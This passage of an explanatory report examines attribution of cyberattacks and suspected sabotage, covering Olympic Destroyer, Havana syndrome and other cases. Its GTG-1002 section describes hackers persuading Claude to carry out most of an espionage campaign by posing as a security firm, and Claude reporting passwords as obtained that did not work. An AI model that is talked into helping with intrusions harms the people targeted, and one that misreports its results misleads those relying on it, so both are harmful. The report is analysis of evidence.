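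Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was behind it. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had framed itself, but thought this unlikely because the attackers could not have counted on anyone discovering the forgery. It also noted that Sofacy, a Russian-language group, had used similar hosting services, but wondered whether someone was trying to frame Sofacy as well.

By then anonymous American officials had told The Washington Post that Russian military spies were responsible. Kaspersky fairly complained that such reports contained nothing anyone could verify, but the officials were probably right. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers with a series of attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names two of them as developers of parts of Olympic Destroyer. The officers belonged to Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm,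 not to Sofacy. They had a plausible motive, since a doping scandal had barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag at the Games. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment accuses the officers of making the code look like the work of Lazarus. These allegations have not been through a trial either.

### What "high confidence" means

Governments often announce attributions with phrases such as "high confidence" or "almost certainly", which answer different questions. American intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gives analysts seven bands for expressing how probable something is:

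| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes the basis for a judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the subject. An analyst might put the chance of Russian involvement at 70% after one afternoon with one server log, and still put it at 70% after six months with a dozen good sources. The first judgement deserves low confidence and could change completely the next day. The threshold rule uses only the probability, but low confidence gives a government deciding whether to act a reason to wait for more evidence if waiting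 would do little harm.

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. But it does not define high, moderate or low confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University found that agencies consequently use the terms inconsistently. Some private companies have written their own definitions. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources and few gaps in the intelligence.

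British officials do not have to follow the American rule. On the day of the GRU charges, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had assessed "with high confidence" that Unit 74455 had "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out all the attacks it listed. The percentage gives the probability that this unit was responsible, and "high confidence" means the agency thought its evidence was good. The agency judged the unit's purpose separately, concluding that the Olympic attack was almost certainly sabotage. In attributing the attacks to the unit, it did not state whether Russia's political leaders had ordered them.

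It is also unclear whether the 95% applies to each of the nine attacks or to the whole list. If each attribution had a 95% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all nine were right would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The real figure is probably higher, because evidence tying one attack to the unit often helps tie the others to it. Still, a reader could be much more confident in the whole list than the agency was.

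### GTG-1002 and Anthropic's evidence

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI model Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

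Anthropic could see more of this campaign than most private investigators see of an attack. An investigator at one victim would have found traces of widely available hacking tools, which are weak evidence of who used them. Anthropic had the attackers' accounts and their instructions to Claude, and could link attacks on different organisations. This is good evidence for the operational judgement that one group was running a single campaign. The strategic judgement that the group worked for China needed further evidence, which Anthropic's report did not present.

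Security researchers objected to how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the file signatures and internet addresses that other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Without them, a possible victim could not search its own network for the intruder, and other companies could not compare GTG-1002 with Chinese groups they already knew. Some critics also suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Claude's independence, because the story advertised how powerful its product was. Anthropic reported that some of the passwords Claude listed as obtained did not work.

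These objections do not show that Anthropic blamed the wrong country. The company may have had good reasons to keep its evidence private, including not wanting to teach attackers how it had caught them. But its "high confidence" described evidence that readers could not see, and gave no probability that China was responsible.

Such campaigns may also make the usual clues less useful. A group that relies on a commercial model and standard tools writes less code of its own for investigators to compare. The model can also write fluent English for operators who can't and work while they sleep, which can hide their native language and time zone.

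### Better evidence that outsiders cannot check

Public attributions now tend to have a firmer basis than the suspicion of Iraq did in 1998. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. Investigators can compare a new attack with years of earlier ones, and rival companies examine the same malware and correct one another, as they did after the Olympics. Prosecutors who name individual officers and describe their accounts also risk more embarrassment if they are wrong than an official who voices a suspicion about a country.

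Governments increasingly coordinate their accusations, as Britain and the United States did over the Olympics. Later accusations add little to the first if the governments rely on shared intelligence.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government's attribution is sound. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official attributions mention evidence and that few give a level of confidence or likelihood. In October 2016, American agencies said they were confident that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that their statement provided no evidence. Governments often most want to hide their best evidence, because publishing an intercepted order, for example, tells the attacker which network to secure. A government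 can therefore be right about who attacked it but unwilling to release anything that would persuade a sceptic.

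## Infrastructure failures first blamed on foreign sabotage

When a pump burns out or a power grid collapses, officials first have to establish whether there was an attack, which was not in doubt for Sony Pictures or the Winter Olympics. Some people blame a foreign enemy before anyone has checked. In Illinois in 2011, Vermont in 2016 and Spain in 2025, investigators found no sign of the attacks that had made the news. The causes of several cable breaks in the Baltic Sea are still in dispute.

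### The Illinois water pump, 2011

The Curran-Gardner Public Water District, outside Springfield, ran its equipment through a SCADA system, which lets operators monitor and control machinery from a computer. Jim Mimlitz, the contractor who logged in from Russia, had helped set up the system. He told Kim Zetter that someone at the district had phoned him in June 2011 and asked him to look at some data charts. He said he had used his own credentials, changed nothing, and not mentioned that he was abroad. Zetter (2011) traces what happened next in a Wired article, *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*.

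On 8 November, after a pump failed, the district called in a computer repairman, who found the Russian address in the logs beside Mimlitz's username. The district told the Environmental Protection Agency, a step that one of the district's trustees described as a precaution. The information then reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion centre" where state police pool information with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other agencies. On 10 November the centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion".

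According to the report, an intruder from Russia had turned the SCADA system on and off until the pump burned out. Mimlitz said the logs showed no such switching. The report also mentioned glitches in the district's remote access over the previous two or three months. Mimlitz attributed these to another contractor's changes to an old computer.

The report assumed that hackers had stolen Mimlitz's password. This was possible, but the log would have shown the same username whether Mimlitz or a thief had connected. A thief would also have had to wait five months after connecting before breaking the pump.

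The centre sent the report to a mailing list of emergency managers and others. A copy reached Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant, who blogged about it and gave details to reporters. Dozens of news stories followed, some comparing the incident to Stuxnet.

ICS-CERT, the DHS team responsible for industrial control systems, learned of the report only on 16 November. It obtained a log file, found nothing in it to support the claim and sent investigators to the plant. A week later, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) reported that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia. The bulletin did not explain the Russian log-in, but Mimlitz himself did so in the press on 30 November and 1 December.

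No agency accepted responsibility for the report. The state police said that DHS and other agencies had compiled it and that the fusion centre had only distributed it. DHS replied that Illinois had produced it, and that a DHS report would have needed approval from six DHS offices. The state police opened an internal review but gave priority to finding out how Weiss had obtained the document.

### Burlington Electric, 2016

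On 29 December 2016 the FBI and DHS published a joint report on Russian hacking, which included code they believed the hackers had used against the Democratic National Committee. The Obama administration announced new sanctions on Russia the same day. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, then scanned its computers for signs of the same hackers. According to the South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop*, an employee's laptop reportedly triggered an alert when it connected to a suspicious internet address as he checked his Yahoo email.

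The utility reported this to federal officials on Friday 30 December. Someone in the government apparently told The Washington Post before investigators had worked out what happened. That day the paper ran the headline "Russian hackers penetrated U.S. electricity grid through a utility in Vermont".

The laptop was not connected to the utility's grid systems. The Post added an editor's note admitting that the claim about the grid was wrong, but still described the computer as "hacked". In the new headline, reproduced in iMediaEthics' *U.S. Electric Grid not penetrated by Russian hackers, WashPost posts Editor's note*, it still blamed a "Russian operation". The Post withdrew that part of the story in a second article, which Fortune (2017) summarised on 3 January, reporting that the incident might have nothing to do with Russian hackers. Investigators had found that the laptop contained Neutrino,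 a common malicious program that often spreads through online advertising.

Burlington Electric's first statement probably added to the confusion. Rappler quotes the utility as saying it had scanned for "the malware signature" and "detected the malware" on one laptop. A reader would naturally infer that the laptop contained Russian code. Fortune could not tell whether officials had given the Post false information, reporters had made false assumptions, or both.

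An alert of this kind is weak evidence when many organisations are searching for the same signs. Suppose a thousand utilities check their networks against a government list, and Russian hackers have broken into one of them. If the check always detects a real break-in but also produces an alert at 5% of the other utilities, there will be about 50 false alarms and one true one, so any given alert has about a 2% chance of being real. Odds like these were enough to justify reporting the alert, but not the Post's headline.

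### The Iberian blackout, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Less than four hours later, The Olive Press' *A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack* (2025) quoted Juan Manuel Moreno, president of Andalusia's regional government, making the claim in its title, and described him as the first government official to suggest that a foreign power was responsible.

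Other leaders were more careful. António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote that day that there were no indications of a cyberattack, and Portugal's grid operator also saw no sign of one. That evening the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said he had not ruled out any theory. The next day Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said its early investigation had found "no intrusion", and Agence France-Presse's *Spain, Portugal rule out cyberattack for massive blackout* (2025) reported that both governments had rejected the idea of a cyberattack. But Spain's top criminal court had announced an inquiry into possible cyber sabotage, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

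The court's inquiry was reasonable, because a day of checks might not detect a skilled intruder. Iranian engineers had overlooked Stuxnet for far longer. But Moreno had inferred an attack from the size of the blackout, which was poor evidence because a cyberattack that blacked out two countries would have been as unprecedented as an accident that did. He also could not have given much weight to the correct, innocent explanation, because no European grid had ever failed in this way.

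In June, a Spanish government committee blamed the blackout on unstable voltage. The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on 20 March 2026. The panel found no single root cause. Its chairs came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected.

The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and power lines without doing useful work. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can keep the voltage down by absorbing it. The slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) show how this protection failed:

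- From 10:30 the voltage varied noticeably, and the grid later began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations, but the steps they took also raised the voltage.
- Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand, which took too long.
- At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. This also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
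- At 12:33:16 generators supplying 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz. One second later another 928 megawatts went, in five provinces.
- By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Each disconnection pushed the voltage up and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the grid, but this could not fix the excessive voltage. Many solar and wind plants were operating in a mode that did not respond to voltage changes, and some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required. Many plants also had protective settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

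This account is much stronger evidence against sabotage than Red Eléctrica's first check, because it explains each step of the collapse without an intruder. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, had already said in October 2025 that nothing in the panel's findings pointed to a cyberattack. By then the public debate was mostly about whether Spain relied too much on renewable energy.

### How quickly the corrections came, and who saw them

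| Incident | First claim of an attack | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois pump | 10 November 2011 | ICS-CERT's bulletin, 23 November | 13 days |
| Burlington Electric | 30 December 2016 | The Post's second article, by 3 January | At most 4 days |
| Iberian blackout | 28 April 2025 | Grid operator's statement, 29 April | 1 day |

The corrections came sooner when the people with the evidence answered the claim directly, as Burlington Electric did with the laptop and Red Eléctrica did with its own network records. Correction took longer in Illinois, where the investigators best able to read the logs did not hear of the report for six days and then took another week to check it.

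Ruling out a cyberattack also took much less time than finding the cause. Spaniards learned within a day that Red Eléctrica had found no intrusion, but waited nearly eleven months for the final explanation.

In Spain the denial probably reached most people who had heard the accusation, because the international press covered both within about a day and Costa was better known than Moreno. The Burlington correction was less effective because people who had read the first headline would see the editor's note only if they went back to the article, where the new headline still blamed Russia. The local newspaper, the Burlington Free Press, also reported that hackers had breached the grid, and it had to publish its own correction.

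The Illinois claim went to the fusion centre's mailing list, to Congress and the intelligence community in a DHS briefing, and to the public. ICS-CERT addressed the public in a bulletin and, unusually, named the utility because the original report had already leaked. Neither the bulletin nor Zetter's article mentions a correction to the mailing list or to the briefing's readers. These two groups had the most reason to trust the claim because they had received it through official channels.

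### Anchors and cables in the Baltic Sea

Since 2023, merchant ships dragging their anchors have damaged several cables in the Baltic Sea. Many Europeans feared that Russia was using the ships for attacks it could deny. Some of the ships belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 ageing vessels, which have obscure owners and export Russian oil and other sanctioned goods.

The Cook Islands-flagged tanker Eagle S damaged a power cable and four telecommunications cables on 25 December 2024. After the first break, Finnish authorities contacted the crew, who falsely said both anchors were up and secure. The ship carried on for more than three hours and broke the other four cables before Finnish forces boarded it. At their trial, the captain and two other officers blamed the ship's loss of speed on engine trouble and pointed to the bad weather.

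No court has yet decided whether the ship's officers are guilty. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the judges regarded the damage as an "incident of navigation". Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries can prosecute officers over such an incident.

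The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned this decision on 27 August 2026 and sent the case back. Martin (2026) reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* that the judges accepted the anchor might first have dropped by accident, but held that the crew's actions after the authorities contacted them were not accidental. The officers and the shipping company have asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal and were still waiting for an answer in late October.

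Finnish prosecutors have had more success over the Fitburg, a cargo ship that dragged its anchor gear for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced its Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and its Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months. According to the Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*, the court found that the anchor was secure when the ship left St Petersburg, that its lock worked, and that someone lowered it before the ship left Russian waters. The court also found that both men knew it was dragging and let the ship continue. They deny any crime, and the captain's lawyers plan to appeal.

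The prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered, and none of the findings in the Helsinki Times' account involves an order from the Russian state. Reports in English call the offence "aggravated sabotage", which could suggest that the court had found a Russian plot. If the judgment stands, it settles whether these two men acted knowingly, but not who lowered the anchor or why.

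Martin also reports that officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas said their governments were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The officials were anonymous and gave no evidence in his article, which appeared before the Fitburg verdict. That verdict contradicts the view that all the damage was accidental, but the officials could still be right that the Kremlin did not direct it.

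Much of the known evidence fits either an accident or sabotage. Officers who feared arrest or a huge repair bill would have reason to lie about their anchor whether or not anyone had ordered them to drag it. The location of the damage is poor evidence of a plan, because the Gulf of Finland has so many cables. The Fitburg's anchor gear crossed nine of them and a gas pipeline, so almost any ship that dragged an anchor that far would put something at risk. Old, badly maintained ships also have more accidents, which weakens the case for inferring sabotage from a ship's links to the shadow fleet.

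Records from the ships could help distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. If engine trouble slowed the Eagle S, its engine logs should show a fault. If the engine was working normally and the crew increased power, they had probably noticed that the ship was pulling against something. Bridge recordings might reveal when they realised what it was and whether they kept going to avoid a delay.

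To show that the Russian state was responsible, investigators would need evidence from beyond the ship, such as messages to the captain, unexplained payments or the same contact behind several voyages. They could also check how often similar ships drag their anchors for hours in waters without cables. If this is common, the Baltic cases are more likely to have been accidents. Finding no messages would be weaker evidence of an accident, since someone could have given a captain his orders in person before he left port.

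## Havana syndrome and the search for a directed-energy weapon

Havana syndrome is the name for the sudden headaches, dizziness, ear pain, nausea and trouble thinking that American officials first reported in Cuba in late 2016. The US government calls the episodes anomalous health incidents. Doctors and intelligence officers have disagreed for ten years about whether the patients have a physical injury, what caused it and whether anybody meant to hurt them. Many of the people affected believe that Russia attacked them with a directed-energy weapon, which would harm its target with a beam of microwaves or similar energy. Published evidence hasn't proved an attack on any particular person, but it hasn't ruled out attacks on a few of them either.

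### From one embassy to more than 1,500 reports

A CIA officer in Havana reported the first case on 30 December 2016, after feeling strong pressure in his head and hearing a loud buzzing, according to Dnes.bg's *Ако "хаванският синдром" е мит, защо САЩ тестват енергийни оръжия?* By August 2017 the embassy had 24 confirmed cases. In The New Republic's *Transcript*, the journalist Jack Hitt says the first people affected heard noises at home at night as loud as a jet taking off, so the early theory was a sonic weapon.

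The State Department flew the patients home, cut the embassy's staff by 60% and warned Americans not to travel to Cuba. It expelled two Cuban diplomats in May 2017 and 15 more that October. The official reason for the expulsions was that Cuba had failed to protect the Americans, but President Trump said he believed Cuba was responsible, which Cuba denied. The accusation suited Trump, who had campaigned against the recent thaw in relations, although he may also have believed it. If there was no weapon, the United States punished Cuba over attacks that never happened. Most people who now think there was a weapon suspect Russia, and if they are right, Cuba may have known about the attacks but probably did not carry them out.

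Reports soon came from other countries. In 2017, Mark Lenzi, a security officer at the American consulate in Guangzhou, China, heard a sound like a marble rolling down a metal funnel, and he and his family then fell ill, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Havana Syndrome report finds U.S. government tested energy weapon*. In 2021 the Pentagon asked its workforce of more than two million people to report possible incidents, and Congress passed a law to compensate employees with brain injuries. By January 2022 the CIA was reviewing about a thousand cases. The total had passed 1,500 by January 2026, according to CBS News' *Device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome obtained by U.S. government*. Far fewer people have sought military medical care. CBS News' *Sens. Jeanne Shaheen, Susan Collins urge Pentagon not to sideline Havana Syndrome* puts the number at 334 as of 2024.

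The growth in reports is weak evidence about the cause. Suppose one employee in a thousand has a sudden, unexplained bout of dizziness or headache each year. Two million employees would then have 2,000 such episodes a year without any attacks. Real victims would also be more likely to come forward once they knew where to report.

### What doctors found

Four studies compared patients with healthy people or with standard test scores. Teams at the University of Pennsylvania ran the first two, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran the other two.

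| Study | Patients | Control group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, clinical (2018) | 21 | None | Problems with thinking, balance, vision and hearing, resembling concussion |
| Pennsylvania, imaging (2019) | 40 | 48 | About 5% less white matter in the brain, and weaker connections in some networks |
| NIH, imaging (2024) | 81 | 48 | No significant differences after correction for the number of comparisons |
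| NIH, clinical (2024) | 86 | 30 | Few differences in tests, but more fatigue, depression, post-traumatic stress and reported imbalance |

Randel Swanson and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined their 21 patients an average of 203 days after the episodes. They concluded that the patients seemed to have injuries to widespread brain networks without having had a blow to the head. The neuropsychologists Sergio Della Sala and Roberto Cubelli objected that the paper treated scores below the 40th percentile as signs of impairment, although 40% of healthy people score that low on any one test. If a healthy person takes ten independent tests, the chance of staying above that threshold on all of them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%. With a threshold at the 5th percentile, the chance is 60%. Real test scores are correlated, so the actual chances are somewhat higher, but most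 healthy people would still fail at least one test with the threshold at the 40th percentile.

A mediocre score could mean that an exceptionally able official had got worse, but without results from before the episode, Swanson's team could not tell a decline from a weakness that was already there. The second Pennsylvania study did use controls, but it reported that the clinical importance of the differences was uncertain.

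The NIH studies were larger and used better comparisons, with clinical controls that included people in similar jobs. Doctors diagnosed 28% of the patients with functional neurological disorders, in which the nervous system works badly without visible damage and the symptoms are real. The scans showed some differences, including weaker connections in one brain network, but these were not significant after the researchers corrected for having made many comparisons. The correction was sensible because twenty tests on identical groups can be expected to produce about one "significant" difference by chance.

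The NIH researchers could easily have missed a small group of injured people. With 81 patients and 48 controls, one comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally vary). If eight patients had injuries that changed a measurement by two standard deviations, the average for all 81 would move by only 0.2 standard deviations. Many patients also reached the NIH months after their episodes, too late for most blood tests that detect recent brain injury.

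The patients' campaigner lenbermd (2026) says in *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment* that his reanalysis found weaker connections among patients with the most typical symptoms. This finding is worth testing on new patients, but it is weak evidence on its own because the original researchers had already seen a difference in the same network, and it was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

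The NIH stopped its research in August 2024 after an internal inquiry found that some people had been coerced into taking part, though not by NIH researchers. The coercion was a serious ethical failure and could have affected who joined the study, but it does not explain why their scans looked normal.

### Crickets and microwaves

In October 2017 the Associated Press published a recording of a noise that people had heard in Havana. In 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata reported that it matched the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket in pitch and pulse rate. The pulses in the recording were less regular than a cricket's, but when the biologists played a cricket's call indoors, echoes produced the same irregularity. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had privately concluded in 2018 that insects had most likely made the sounds in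 at least eight of the first 21 incidents.

The crickets explain the noise but not necessarily the illness. Frightened people had mistaken an ordinary sound for an attack, which supports the idea that expectation contributed to their symptoms. The recording also largely rules out a sonic weapon, but it is not evidence against microwaves, because it could not have captured a sound they produced.

Scientists have known since the 1960s that people can hear pulsed microwaves. Each pulse warms head tissue very slightly, but so quickly that the tissue expands and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. The person hears clicks or buzzing that seem to come from inside or close to the head, but a nearby microphone picks up nothing. This would explain a loud noise that seems to have a direction and fades when the person moves away. It is much less clear that a weapon could cause lasting injury this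 way without burning anyone.

A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in December 2020 that directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible mechanism for the cases with these distinctive early symptoms. It thought several factors probably explained the other cases. The committee lacked some of the medical and classified information it needed, and it did not identify an attacker.

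In February 2022 an expert panel convened by the intelligence agencies, with access to secret material, reached a similar conclusion. It found that pulsed electromagnetic energy "plausibly explains the core characteristics" of the incidents, as Strobel and Nakashima report in *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway*, and that psychological and social factors alone could not account for those characteristics. The panel had interviewed people accidentally exposed to electromagnetic energy.

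David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, chaired both groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams. More importantly, a mechanism can be plausible without being probable. The 2022 panel asked what could produce the core symptoms, while the intelligence agencies had to decide whether anyone had used such a mechanism.

### The agencies' verdicts

In January 2022 the CIA judged that a foreign country was probably not behind most cases. It attributed the majority to medical conditions, stress and environmental causes but could not explain about two dozen. In March 2023 US intelligence agencies jointly assessed that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" (5–20%) to be responsible. They had found no credible evidence of a weapon, and they had intercepted conversations in which American adversaries were surprised by the incidents and denied involvement.

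The surprise is good evidence against a widely known programme but weaker evidence against a secret unit, because most officials in its own country would know nothing about the unit's operations.

In January 2025 the CIA and four other agencies still judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, but two agencies changed their assessments. Strobel and Nakashima's sources identified those two as the NSA and the National Ground Intelligence Center, an army agency that studies foreign weapons. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of Americans. The other saw the same chance that such a device existed but doubted that anyone had used it on the people reporting symptoms. Both had low confidence in their judgements.

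Republicans on a House intelligence subcommittee had called the 2023 assessment unsound. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, cited "reliable evidence" that foreign adversaries had caused some cases, according to Newsmax's *CNN* (2026), but the public has not seen that evidence. On 11 June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both the 2023 assessment and its 2025 update. *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026) reports that her office justified the withdrawal by saying the analysts had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed other interpretations, relied on an ethically flawed medical study and limited the collection of new intelligence.

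The last charge, if true, is the most damaging, because failing to find a weapon is evidence against one only if somebody has searched properly. But Gabbard's memo did not conclude that attacks had occurred, and it gave no date for a replacement assessment. She left the 2022 expert panel's report in force.

In CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*, a former CIA officer who worked on the inquiry gave some support to the charge. He said colleagues told him on arrival that their job was "to bring down the temperature". Mediaite's *‘The Biggest Coverup’* quotes him as saying that blaming a state would have amounted to a declaration of war, which the government did not want. That would be a sound reason to demand strong evidence before retaliating, but it should not have affected the analysts' estimate of how probable an attack was.

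According to Lillis, William Burns expected to find that Russia was responsible when he became CIA director in 2021, but he gradually changed his mind as analysts found nothing linking Russia to the cases.

### A Russian unit and two devices

In 2024 The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, and its partners at *60 Minutes* and *Der Spiegel* blamed Unit 29155 of the GRU. They had found signs that its officers were near some of the incidents, and a document recording a payment to one officer for work on "non-lethal acoustic weapons". The Insider's *«Самое масштабное сокрытие правды за всю мою взрослую жизнь»* says the evidence has since become stronger. Russia denies the allegations.

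The unit has a record of sabotage and poisonings abroad, which makes it a reasonable suspect. But the payment concerned acoustic weapons, and the current theory involves microwaves. The officers' travels are also hard to interpret, because Russian spies often visit the cities where American spies work. If someone from the unit had a 2% chance of being in town for an unrelated reason during any given incident, 1,500 reports would include about 30 coincidences.

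Phone records could help investigators check whether Russian phones were near American officials who fell ill. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* (Biddle, 2026) reported in July that a government task force was using Anomaly 6, a company that tracks phones. For a fair comparison, the task force would also have to count how often the same phones were near officials who stayed healthy.

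The best new evidence concerns what such a device could do. In 2024 a Norwegian government scientist who thought pulsed microwaves were harmless built a machine to prove it and tested it on himself. Strobel and Nakashima's sources say he developed neurological symptoms, though not the same ones as in a "classic" case. He had expected to feel nothing, so expectation is a poor explanation for his symptoms. However, the account comes from anonymous officials and covers only one person, and much is still unknown about the dose, the injury and whether he had some other condition.

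Late that year, undercover agents from the Department of Homeland Security bought a different device with Pentagon money. It fits in a backpack, emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. The purchase became public in January 2026. In March, *60 Minutes* reported that the military had tested the device on rats and sheep, and that their injuries resembled those of patients. Its unnamed sources also described classified videos, which the programme's reporters had not seen. In one, the sources said, a man with a backpack enters a restaurant in Istanbul just before two FBI agents and their families clutch their heads.

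If these accounts are right, the CIA's old objection that such a weapon would have to be as big as a truck no longer holds. The maker of a podcast on the syndrome, writing for Dnes.bg, had built a microwave device from commercial parts, and it needed a large, conspicuous dish. Fitting one in a backpack would therefore be a considerable achievement, and the Pentagon has published no test results that outside engineers could use to check the claim.

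Even if the device worked as a weapon, most of the accusation would remain unproved. CBS News' *Former CIA officer criticizes the agency's investigation into Havana Syndrome* says that the sellers belonged to a Russian criminal network and that nobody has connected this device to a particular incident. According to Strobel and Nakashima, the government had not conclusively determined who built it. A weapon that criminals can sell to undercover agents could have had several previous owners, so Russian parts are weak evidence that the Kremlin ordered an attack.

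The Pentagon now treats the danger as real enough to prepare for. In February 2026 it moved its investigating team to its research and engineering office. Two senators had warned that the move might sideline the team, while defence officials said the work had become more technical. In July the Pentagon renamed the team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team and said it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). The payments are not an admission of attacks, since officials had always said they would help people whatever had made them ill.

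New cases are still being reported. Blick's *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains* relays a report by the journalist Catherine Herridge that doctors at Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington, had treated at least six people with suspicious symptoms since the summer of 2026. The hospital had not replied to her. That autumn, two *60 Minutes* producers, Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, published a book accusing Russia of the attacks and parts of the US government of covering them up. Their interviews with patients are detailed, but the evidence that would settle the matter is still classified.

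### Four explanations

Supporters of the weapon theory can point to a few striking cases. The Insider describes a CIA officer in Central Asia who, one morning in December 2020, felt a powerful vibration in his head and chest, as did his wife and four-year-old son. The vibration was strongest near a bedroom window facing a block of flats. All three later had proteins in their blood that normally indicate a brain injury. A migraine or ordinary anxiety would not easily explain this in three people at once. If the laboratory results are accurate, the family had some common exposure. The Insider changed the officer's name and has not published the medical records, so independent doctors cannot check whether a toxin or a laboratory error could explain the results.

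Other researchers think the syndrome is a collection of ordinary conditions. Inner-ear disease, migraine, infections and old concussions can all cause sudden dizziness and pain. In 2019 a Canadian team suggested that pesticides used against mosquitoes had harmed diplomats in Havana. A mix of causes would account for the variety of symptoms, and it fits the CIA's success in explaining most of the cases it reviewed. It accounts less well for people who felt a sudden force from one direction that stopped when they moved.

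Stress and expectation could connect cases that have different physical origins. The first patients worked in a country whose security services watched them closely, and their colleagues soon warned them about a mysterious weapon. A person who believes in such a weapon will pay close attention to every headache and odd noise, and worry can prolong dizziness and disturb sleep and concentration. In a 2019 report, the FBI raised the possibility of "social contagion", according to Business Standard's *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026). This explanation does not imply that patients are pretending, but it cannot account for the earliest cases unless something else started them, and it does not fit people who fell ill before they had heard of the syndrome.

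A mixture of causes fits the evidence best. Most of the 1,500 reports probably have ordinary explanations, and fear has probably made some people's symptoms worse. A few of the reports could be the result of attacks. The devices make this more credible than it was in 2023, although no public evidence shows that any attack took place.

### A label without a test

The mixed explanation is also the hardest to disprove, because an "anomalous health incident" is an episode that somebody finds unexplained, with no required laboratory finding. When doctors trace a case to an inner-ear infection, they can take it off the list, but this is not evidence that the remaining patients weren't attacked. The remaining cases can't prove an attack either, because the suspected weapon leaves no fragment or chemical behind and most symptoms have many other possible causes.

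The agencies and their critics have often been arguing about different groups of reports. If 15 of the 1,500 reports were attacks, an analyst who denied that a foreign adversary was behind the reported incidents would be right about 99% of them, but the critics would still be right that Russia or somebody else had attacked 15 Americans. Evidence about the other 1,485 reports cannot settle whether those 15 were attacks.

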